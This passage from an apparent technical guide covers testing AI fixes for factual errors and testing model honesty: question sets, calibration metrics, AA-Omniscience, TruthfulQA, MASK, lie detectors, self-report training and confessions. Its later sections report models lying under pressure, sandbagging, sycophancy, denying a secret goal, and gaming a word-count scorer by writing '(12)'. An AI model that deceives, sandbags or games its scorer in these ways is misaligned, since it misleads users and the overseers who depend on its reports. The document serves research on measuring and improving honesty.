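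Shi and colleagues interpret the high abstention rates on unanswerable factual questions as a sign that their models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their test can't establish this because it included no answerable factual questions, so a model that output "I don't know" for every question outside mathematics would have scored 100%.

The birthday test with new obscure names and Einstein's is fairer because only the name in the question changes. A model could still pass by relying on how common a name is, so the test should include some little-known people whose birthdays the model gave correctly before training.

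Even well-targeted abstention does little to reduce falsehoods that the model is confident about. A model that has learned a popular myth may be 95% sure of it, which is above the threshold for answering whenever λ is below 19. The model will probably keep repeating the myth unless the training questions include it or something close to it.

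## Measuring whether errors fell or moved

To find out whether a fix reduced a model's errors or only moved them, a developer has to ask the model the same wide range of questions before and after the fix and compare the answers one by one.

### Five sets of questions

Suppose the falsehood is "3 July" as Adam Kalai's birthday. The test needs five sets:

1. **The target question**, word for word, many times over in fresh conversations.
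2. **Paraphrases**, including other languages, yes-or-no versions ("Was he born on 3 July?") and questions that describe the person without naming him. Ten is a sensible minimum, since Kim and colleagues' results settled after about that many.
3. **Neighbouring claims**. Some should change with the birthday, such as his star sign. Others should stay as they are, such as where he works, or the birthdays of people with similar names. RippleEdits and HalluEditBench offer patterns for writing them.
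4. **Unrelated facts** from many subjects. The set should mix facts the model usually gets right with facts it usually gets wrong. A set of easy questions can't show a drop in guessing, and a set of very hard ones can't show lost knowledge.
5. **Unanswerable questions**, such as the birthday of an invented person. The only good reply is that the model doesn't know, or that it can find no such person.

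The fourth and fifth sets each expose failures that the other can miss. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect result on unanswerable questions but gets no unrelated facts right.

The developer should write all five sets before making the fix, and keep everything except the target question out of the training data. Otherwise the model may partly learn how to answer the test questions themselves, as a model in Spracklen and colleagues' package experiment did with the fixed list of requests it was trained on.

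### Running the test and marking the replies

Both versions of the model need the same system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning mode and web search access. It also helps to run the old version twice, because some answers will differ between runs even when the model hasn't changed. The difference between the old and new versions has to be larger than this to be evidence that the fix had an effect.

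A grader then labels each reply as right, wrong or abstaining. Broken text needs its own label, or a row of blank spaces will be counted as a success, as it was in Yao and colleagues' unlearning experiment.

Hedged replies are harder to mark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, uses a language model as the marker and gives it worked examples. In one example, a model says it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The marker has to count this as "not attempted", even though Ginet is the right answer. That is reasonable for a knowledge test. In a test of a suppressed falsehood, the same rule would count "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July" as an abstention, even though the user would still read the false date. A developer should therefore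 log hedged replies separately.

Automatic markers have other quirks. Under Jackson and colleagues' instructions, "25" is partly correct when the answer is 24.8, but "1.5" is incorrect when the answer is version 1.5.0. These quirks do less harm if the same marker judges both versions of the model with the same instructions. A person should also check a sample without knowing which version wrote each reply.

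Last, the developer should keep the text of every wrong answer and check whether the old version ever gave it. This takes many samples of the old version's answers. If the old version gave a particular wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that it never appears in twenty samples, in which case the developer would mistakenly log it as new. With sixty samples, the chance is about 5%.

### Two fixes that tie on the target

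The next two tables use invented numbers to describe one model before and after two imaginary fixes for the same false birthday. Fix A trains the model on the right date and also rewards "I don't know" across many other questions. Fix B writes the right date directly into the weights. Each set has 100 replies, and each cell gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

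| Question set (invented numbers) | Before | After fix A | After fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target question | 0 / 95 / 5 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 95 / 3 / 2 |
| Paraphrases | 0 / 92 / 8 | 88 / 6 / 6 | 61 / 35 / 4 |
| Neighbouring claims | 60 / 30 / 10 | 58 / 14 / 28 | 42 / 50 / 8 |
| Unrelated facts | 55 / 35 / 10 | 53 / 15 / 32 | 54 / 36 / 10 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0 / 70 / 30 | 0 / 25 / 75 | 0 / 72 / 28 |

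Fix A cut wrong answers in every set. Fix B raised wrong answers on neighbouring claims from 30 to 50, and more than a third of paraphrases still get a wrong answer. A developer who tested only the target question and unrelated facts would miss these errors, because the two fixes tie on the target question and fix B is one point more accurate on unrelated facts.

Totals can also conceal changes that cancel out, so it is worth following each question from one version to the next. For the 100 neighbouring claims:

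| Before → after (invented numbers) | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Right → wrong | 1 | 21 |
| Right → abstains | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong → abstains | 16 | 1 |
| Wrong → a different wrong answer | 2 | 9 |
| Abstains → wrong | 0 | 4 |
| Abstains → right | 1 | 0 |
| No change | 76 | 60 |

Fix A removed 19 old falsehoods and added 3 new ones. Fix B removed 14 and added 34. Fix B's total rose by only 20, so anyone who looked only at the totals would underestimate how many new falsehoods it added.

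The second table also shows that the new abstentions under fix A mostly replaced wrong answers. The model now abstains on 19 questions that it used to answer, and it had answered 16 of them wrong. Before the fix, a third of its answers in this set were wrong, so if the new abstentions were random, only about six of the 19 would have replaced wrong answers. Sampling the old model repeatedly can show whether those 16 answers were guesses or consistent misconceptions.

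Some differences this small are due to chance. Under fix A, four neighbouring claims went from right to something else and two went the other way, which could easily happen with no real change. Under fix B, 21 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand tests. But this calculation assumes the questions are independent. If twenty of them all depend on the person's age, they are closer to one question asked twenty times, and the developer needs more kinds of neighbouring claims.

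### Measuring calibration

Counting answers as right, wrong or abstentions leaves out how confident the model was. A model that moves from "certainly 3 July" to "3 July, but I'd put that at 20%" has improved, though the counts may not change. A developer can detect this improvement by asking for a confidence level with every answer and comparing those levels with how often the model is right.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and computes

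ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |share right in group g − average confidence in group g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the number of answers altogether. An ECE of 0 means that in every group, the model was right as often as it claimed.

The Brier score works on single answers instead of groups. If qᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

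Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better here too. This measure is the calibration reward that Mohamadi and colleagues tried in training, with the sign reversed.

The two measures can disagree. Take three imaginary models that each answer ten questions and get six right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on five answers, of which three are right, and 60% on the other five, of which three are right | 0.15 | 0.285 |
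| 60% on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right answers and 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |

In the top row, the model assigns 90% confidence to a group of answers of which only 60% are right. That gap of 0.30 applies to half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds 0.1² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 60%, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.85, so the Brier score is 0.285.

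The model in the middle row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy. The last model has an ECE of 0.10 because its confidence is slightly too low on right answers and slightly too high on wrong ones, yet it separates the two completely. The Brier score reflects this separation, so a developer should compute both it and ECE.

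If a fix makes the model stop answering the questions it is least confident about, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) over the remaining answers can fall even though its confidence estimates are no more accurate. The tester should therefore compare both versions on the same questions. To do this, the tester can ask for a best guess and a percentage confidence every time, even when the model would otherwise abstain.

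Small tests also exaggerate ECE. With ten answers in each group, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of around 0.1 by chance alone. A developer with only a hundred questions should use few groups and rely more on the Brier score.

### Three percentages and how each can mislead

Published results usually give percentages instead of full counts. Besides accuracy, these include the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct. Another is accuracy on attempted questions, which is right answers divided by the questions the model tried to answer. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows one model and three modified versions of it, each answering 100 questions.

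| Version (invented numbers) | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Accuracy on attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 40% | 71% |
| Knows more facts | 70 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 50% | 82% |
| Guesses whenever unsure | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Answers only the easiest | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 0% | 100% |

Guessing raises accuracy. Answering only the easiest questions gives perfect scores on the other two measures but leaves the user with almost no answers. The version with more factual knowledge gives fewer wrong answers than the original but has a worse hallucination rate, because the rate divides by the number of responses that were not correct, which fell from 50 to 30.

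A real model shows a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience's main metric, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. But its hallucination rate also rose by 14 points, to 50%, so either figure alone would be misleading.

### AA-Omniscience v1.1

AA-Omniscience reports enough figures to work out how many answers were right and wrong. Its questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and each has a short, exact answer. The models get no search tools. Jackson and colleagues tell them beforehand that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the results describe models that have had an explicit invitation to abstain. The main score is

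net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. This is a penalty of λ = 1, which sets the threshold for answering at 50%.

Version 1.1 replaced the original in October 2026. Artificial Analysis cut the test from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones and repaired ambiguous ones. It warns against comparing scores across versions. Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 43 on the old questions and has 46 on the new ones, a three-point difference that could arise without any change in the model. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't edit the five question sets between the "before" and "after" runs.

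According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in November 2026, with 68% of answers right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Wrong answers therefore made up about 69% of the responses that were not correct, which is its hallucination rate. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies an accuracy of about 59%.

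| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives between four and five times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Jackson and colleagues consider halving the penalty for a wrong answer in a future version, which would put the two models almost level, at about 57 and 56. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

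These rankings go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. That index is a poor guide to hallucination, because accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the score and the hallucination rate only 5%. A model can therefore rank first and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer.

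Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 on the original version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers each gained 1.8 points, so the net score didn't change. The newer model was more willing to answer, and in effect half of its extra answers were right.

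The change in Google's models was more encouraging. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16, which implies that about 40% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies about 22% were wrong. Wrong answers fell by almost half, while accuracy fell by one point. We can't tell from the scores how Google did this, but a developer who rewarded abstention across many questions would hope for this result.

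### When a low hallucination rate means little

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. The third-highest score was 46, and a model with so few wrong answers would have beaten that by getting more than about 49% of the questions right. Argon must therefore have failed to answer at least half the questions correctly, nearly always because it abstained or was only partly right. That may be a good trade-off for a medical reference tool.

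The lowest rate on the original version was lower still, at 1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The model was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model run without reasoning. Interpreting that rate requires knowing the model's accuracy, because 1% would fit either a model that gets 40 questions in 100 right and almost never guesses or one that gets two right and abstains on nearly all the rest. The second is much more likely for a model this small, since Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises clearly with size.

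The net score doesn't entirely solve this problem. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have earned fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. Leading models now score far higher, but small ones do not. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) calls knowledge a relative strength of that model. Its net score on version 1.1 is −2, compared with −6 for Qwen3.8 27B and −11 for K2 Horizon MoVA 36B. All three would score higher by never answering, even though they answer some questions correctly.

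### TruthfulQA and the problem of learned items

AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of obscure facts. A developer who has suppressed a popular myth may prefer a test about myths, and for years the standard one was TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2021, with 817 questions that some people would answer with a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They wrote many of the questions with GPT-3 in mind and discarded most of those it consistently answered correctly. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones because they had learned more of the myths.

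TruthfulQA counted a reply as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed. A model could therefore score 100% on truthfulness by never answering, so TruthfulQA had to score informativeness separately.

Later models do much better, but their gains are hard to interpret. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so they may be in the newer models' training data. Each question also concerns a single misconception, and there are only 817 questions. A developer who trains a model not to repeat well-known myths is in effect suppressing these falsehoods one at a time, possibly without affecting any others. The model might also learn the style of the test, for instance that a question that sounds like folklore usually calls for a denial.

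The multiple-choice version had a more basic flaw. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about how the options were worded could pick the right one 79.6% of the time without looking at the question. They didn't show that any model used such rules, but a score of 80% on that version is no evidence that a model knows anything about heart attacks. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a new version that offers two options per question and removes these shortcuts. Turner and Kurzeja also advised against HaluEval, the collection that Yao and colleagues used for their unlearning experiment.

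Evidence is mixed on how far gains on one test carry over to others. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Kenneth Li, Oam Patel and colleagues shifted a model's activations in directions learned from the TruthfulQA test. This doubled the truthfulness of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on questions from the same test. On three other sets of factual questions, a related model gained only a few points. Most of the improvement therefore seems limited to questions like TruthfulQA's. But the other sets may require facts that the model never learned, which shifting its activations could not supply.

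*Safetywashing*, a 2024 study of whether safety tests measure anything beyond general ability, found that TruthfulQA scores correlate strongly with a model's overall capability. A better score may therefore only mean that the model knows more, which makes it more accurate but not necessarily more honest.

No single test has replaced TruthfulQA. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are now used to test factual recall, and MASK to test honesty, but their questions are not about popular myths. Some of AA-Omniscience's questions are public and the rest are private. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the two parts differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so if a later model does noticeably better on the public part, it has probably learned those questions. A developer suppressing myths can take a similar precaution by training against half of a list of myths and testing on the other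 half, much like the test that penalises some invented birthdays and then asks about new names.

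## Testing honesty apart from accuracy

The five sets of questions can show whether a model gives fewer wrong answers, but not whether it says what it believes. A model that now gives Kalai's birthday correctly might still put "3 July" in a press release if a customer wants that date. To test for this, a developer has to establish what the model believes, give it a reason to say something else, and check whether its answer changes.

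### How MASK detects a lie

MASK has 1,500 examples. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of them and kept 500 private, to check whether models do better on questions that developers could have trained on. Each example concerns a proposition with a verifiable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. **Ask under pressure.** A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. It might ask for a press statement on behalf of an organisation that the truth would embarrass.
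2. **Ask neutrally.** The program asks about the same proposition three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two questions about related details. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. **Compare.** A second language model works out what each reply asserts. A program then compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

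Applied to the birthday, the two comparisons can come out in any combination:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July every time | 3 July | No | Yes |
| 3 July every time | The right date | No | No |
| The right date every time | The right date | Yes | Yes |
| The right date every time | 3 July | Yes | No |
| A different date each time | Any date | No stable belief | Not counted as a lie |

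The second row is the case of Sartre's prisoner. MASK has a separate category for evasion, when the model avoids committing itself under pressure, but MASK doesn't test whether a model misleads people by leaving out something true.

The method relies on sincere answers to the neutral questions. If a model consistently lies there too, the program records the lie as its belief. The second language model also makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic results agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time.

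The MASK paper also reports a check in which GPT-4o was taken out of its assigned role after each pressured answer and asked whether the answer had been true. Excluding evasions, its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. MASK therefore mostly detects statements that the model will call false once the pressure is gone.

### Do larger models lie less?

Every model in the original study lied often. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model was clearly honest in more than 46% of the examples, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or lacked a stable belief in at least 27%.

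Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the amount of computation used to train them. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but to score lower on honesty (−0.60). The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all examples in which the model lies.

This score penalizes larger models, because a model can lie only where it has a stable belief, and larger models have more stable beliefs. Suppose a small model has stable beliefs on half the examples and a large one on 90%, and each contradicts half of its beliefs. The small model lies in 25% of the examples and the large one in 45%, although they are equally likely to lie when they have a stable belief. This effect could explain some of the negative correlation, but it isn't evidence that larger models are more honest.

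Later results point the other way. *Smarter models lie less*, a forum post, compared MASK's public leaderboard with three tests of general ability, using 24 to 28 models for each. The correlations between ability and not lying were 0.15, 0.47 and 0.52, and only the first was compatible with no relationship. The post also criticises the leaderboard for scoring models by 1 − P(lie), which rises when a model becomes more evasive or less consistent.

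Honesty scores in 2026 vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of around 45% for Meta's Code World Model and most of the models it was compared with, but 88.3% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.1%. These two sets of figures may not be comparable, since testers count evasions differently. Still, such large differences between models of similar ability suggest that honesty depends heavily on how developers train a model after pretraining.

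Honesty can also change without any new knowledge. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, honesty scores rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 for Llama 2 13B. The instruction contained no facts about the topics in the test.

### "Are you sure?"

A model's answers vary from one try to the next, so a contradiction between two of them may be due to chance. Suppose a model answers "3 July" 70% of the time and "15 June" 30% of the time, with or without pressure. One neutral answer and one pressured answer will then disagree 42% of the time.

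Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, therefore use four steps:

1. Ask the question neutrally and record the model's belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for example with a threat or an assigned role.
3. Check whether the two answers conflict.
4. Ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model keeps to its pressured answer.

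A model that made a mistake may correct itself when asked "Are you sure?" at the fourth step, so a falsehood it repeats there is better evidence of a lie. This evidence isn't conclusive, because models sometimes repeat an answer just because it is already in the conversation. A developer can measure how often this happens by asking the same question after neutral answers too. Unlike the question Ren and colleagues put to GPT-4o, "Are you sure?" leaves the pressure in place.

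Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They had GPT-5 review the labels using the correct answers and other details of each case, and about a quarter changed. Many of the doubtful cases involved sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, in either direction, but the original labels counted every change towards the user's view as sycophancy.

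Even a real and lasting contradiction may not be a lie. Hopkins and colleagues give three reasons:

- The model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In one of their tests, earlier examples taught models that a star marks the right option. The models then chose starred wrong answers and justified them without mentioning the star. A model may be inventing a plausible reason without any record of the real one.
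- The change may be a reflex. A model with little confidence in its answer may switch when the wording changes, without anything that resembles a plan to mislead.
- The role may change what the model believes. One prompt casts the model as a spokesperson for a drug company whose manager wants to blame a recall on packaging rather than contamination. While playing that role, the model may treat the packaging story as true.

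How often models lie also depends heavily on the type of pressure. In tests of sandbagging, where a model hides an ability, every model lied more than 76% of the time. In the sycophancy tests, the rates were below about 32%. Despite its high score on MASK, gpt-oss-120b lied 41.7% of the time across all the tests, compared with 25.6% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. A developer who tests only one kind of pressure may therefore misjudge how honest a model is.

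Lie detectors trained on some kinds of lie can do much worse on others, which makes it risky to train one once and run it on every new version of a model. Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to judge whether a reply was a lie. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but it reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the untrained model. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize particular kinds of lie. Asking a large model, Qwen3-235B, worked better, scoring 0.98–0.99 without any special training.

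### Training GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes

Developers can also train for honesty directly. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) proposed self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on conversations with two questions. The model answers a factual question, correctly in half the examples and wrongly in the rest. The user then asks whether that answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

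They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 of these conversations and tested it on much longer tasks with secret instructions. In one, the model was told to book a group's travel only on American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and to keep this goal confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it.

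Some of this may be disobedience rather than honesty, because admitting the goal meant breaking an instruction. The training also reduced how often the model followed its developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was probably not the main cause.

One of their experiments puts honesty and accuracy in conflict. It used difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same answer, so by the working definition the model believed that answer. Training the model to call the answer false, which it was, removed most of the improvement on the secret-goal tests. Training it to call the answer true restored much of the improvement. For the honesty training to carry over to those tests, it had to match what the model believed, even when the belief was false.

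The method has a more obvious drawback, since half of the training conversations begin with a wrong answer. In 2026 Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured this drawback and tried to remove it. They asked GPT-4.1 each question in MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, ten times and kept the questions it got right 40–80% of the time. They then trained one copy of the model to admit to wrong answers that the researchers supplied and the model had never given, and another to admit to its own mistakes on the same questions.

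The table shows two of the results. The error rate is for SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly before training. For the concealment test, the researchers presented an answer as the model's own, told the model to argue for it and hide any mistake, and then asked the model whether the answer was true. The score is the percentage of wrong answers that the model called wrong, minus the percentage of right answers that it called wrong.

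| Version of GPT-4.1 | Error rate | Concealment test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9% | About 5 |
| Trained on its own mistakes | 11% | 5 |
| Trained on supplied wrong answers | 48% | 48 |
| Trained with the 2025 recipe | 43% | – |

The untrained model's 9% presumably reflects answers that vary from one try to the next. Training the model on its own mistakes added only two points to this. The trained model readily admitted mistakes without pressure and when told to defend its answer, but when told to conceal the mistake, it did no better than the untrained model.

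Training on supplied answers had the opposite result. The model stayed much more honest under pressure, but it gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it had once got right. The two copies differed even more when the researchers cast the model as a tutor with a hidden goal, such as obtaining the user's email address. The copy trained on supplied answers almost always admitted the goal when asked, while the other copy admitted it much less often.

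The 48% error rate is close to the 50% of first answers that were wrong in the training conversations. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to answer wrongly about half the time and may still have the right answers stored. This would be a problem for a test like MASK, because the model now gives false answers even to neutral questions. The program finds no stable belief if those answers vary, and records a false belief if they stay the same.

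Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for why honesty carried over from supplied answers but not from the model's own mistakes. One was that the model believed its mistakes, so calling them false taught it nothing about honesty. They compared training on mistakes that the model made about 13% of the time with training on mistakes it made about 65% of the time. If belief were the obstacle, training on the rarer mistakes should have worked better, but the results were almost the same.

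Learning only to reject its own answers doesn't explain how the second copy differed from the first. Both copies rejected 89% of wrong answers that came from elsewhere, and the copy trained on its own mistakes rejected 47% of its own wrong answers, compared with 27% for the other copy.

The mechanism remains unknown, and outsiders can't examine GPT-4.1's activations to look for it. All of these results come from that model, mostly from a single training run of each version, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

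In another experiment, researchers trained a model to report honestly in situations where it would otherwise have lied, without first training it to give false answers. The average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52% across five new tests, three of which used models deliberately trained to lie. The training does seem to depend on having dishonest behaviour to correct, because a model that already admits its mistakes learns little from more examples of doing so.

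### When training on falsehoods spreads

If a model can learn honesty from examples that include wrong answers, it might also learn dishonesty from wrong answers alone. Developers need to know whether this happens, because any large set of corrections probably contains some errors.

In a 2026 experiment, two researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B read 400 blog posts, reason about each author's gender and commit to an answer. The model was wrong 29% of the time. They trained one copy of it on the reasoning that had led to right answers and another on the reasoning that had led to wrong ones. For a closer comparison, they also made a second version of the 284 correct responses with only the final answer reversed.

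They then tested the copies on unrelated material, including 90 questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Training on any of the four sets made the model about 14 percentage points less likely to adopt the Chinese Communist Party's framing, whether the conclusions in the set were true or false. The extra training therefore caused the change, not the falsehoods. Results were similar for Gemma 3 27B.

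A model can guess an author's gender wrongly without lying, so the researchers also looked for answers that contradicted information stored in the model. They selected 34 persuasive but wrong responses. In 74% of these cases, a probe on the model's activations identified the author's real gender before the model had begun to reason. Training on the 34 responses made answers about censored subjects somewhat more dishonest but had no effect on MASK scores. The evidence is weak because it comes from so few responses, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

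The effects of other narrow training spread much further. In 2025 researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. Training on good advice did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and subtle errors are also harder to find in a training set.

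Misalignment in that sense covers many kinds of harmful behaviour. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested specifically for dishonesty. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on correct and incorrect answers in several fields and ran parts of MASK. The honesty scores were:

| Training material | Part of MASK | Correct version | Incorrect version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Providing facts | 56.9 | 34.3 |
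| Medical advice | Providing facts | 55.1 | 38.0 |
| Computer code | Disinformation | 71.2 | 36.8 |

The effect had exceptions. Training on wrong mathematics had the opposite effect on the disinformation questions. On a second test of deception, a copy of Llama trained on ordinary instructions with 5% bad medical advice deceived less often than one trained on the ordinary instructions alone (21.1% compared with 25.7%).

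Even a small amount of bad data can lower a model's honesty score. When 1% of the training material was bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 25% from its original level, and Llama's fell by about 8%. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that a similar share of bad data, 1–5%, can cause dishonesty in other fields. Their work comes from the same laboratory as Hu and colleagues' paper and shares some of its authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

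Ordinary tests would not have shown the damage. Qwen2.5-7B trained on data containing 5% bad medical advice did at least as well on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science as a copy trained without it.

It is still unclear why bad medical advice spreads and wrong guesses about gender do not. The reason may be that bad advice harms the person who asked for it, so a model that learns to give it may become more like a careless or malicious adviser in general. A wrong guess about a blogger implies little about anyone's character. The researchers who ran the blog experiment tested a related idea, that falsehoods spread when the training presents them as deception. They told the model to play a deceiver who knows the author's gender and argues for the wrong one, but this had no consistent effect. They suggest that general dishonesty may require something beyond a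 change of framing, such as long tasks in which the model repeatedly succeeds at concealing something.

Falsehoods in training can have very different effects on honesty, and the number of false statements in the training set doesn't predict the effect. GPT-4.1 became more honest under pressure after training on supplied wrong answers that were each followed by an admission. Training on bad medical advice made two other models less honest, and training on wrong guesses about gender made little difference.

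### Confessions and sincere mistakes

OpenAI has tried to reward honesty separately from everything else. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second reply, the confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault never reduces the reward for the main answer.

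*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this might work even when the model can fool its scorer. Suppose a programming task is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of passing by cheating. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve it. A false confession also has a 50% chance of passing. But admitting the cheating is easy, and the admission is easy to check, so an honest confession earns more reward on average than a false one as long as the scorer accepts true confessions more than half the time.

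In one experiment that supports this argument, a model was trained to write sentences of set lengths, but the scorer was bad at counting words. The model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. During the same training run, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour. Confessions usually failed because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake.

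This limits what confessions can do about falsehoods. If a model has wrongly learned that Kalai was born on 3 July, it can give that date, confess that it answered correctly, and be honest both times. Better honesty training wouldn't help, and Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that training the model to disown the date could even make the honesty training less effective.

Confessions should be more useful when the model is guessing, because it can list the date as an uncertainty. But the user still sees the invented date without a warning unless the developer displays the confession or uses it to block the answer. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

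It is also uncertain how much the training improved honesty. The model confessed fairly well before the training, and an analysis found no deliberate omissions in its confessions at that stage. The later gains may have come from more thorough reports, which would still help a developer find errors but would not necessarily mean the model had become more honest.

### Testing honesty before and after a fix

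Conversely, fixing an error may not change how honest the model is. A developer can check by running a test like MASK on the model before and after the fix. One birthday is far too small a sample, so the test needs several hundred propositions on other subjects and more than one kind of pressure, such as a sales role, a threat and a user with strong opinions.

The developer should ask the neutral questions again after the fix. If the old version believed "3 July" and the new one believes the right date, comparing the new version's statements with the old beliefs will count a successful correction as a lie.

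How the developer summarises the results also matters. The next table uses invented numbers for a model tested on the same 1,000 propositions before and after training that rewards "I don't know".

| Result (invented numbers) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No stable belief | 200 | 500 |
| Honest under pressure | 320 | 200 |
| Evasive under pressure | 160 | 100 |
| Lied | 320 | 200 |
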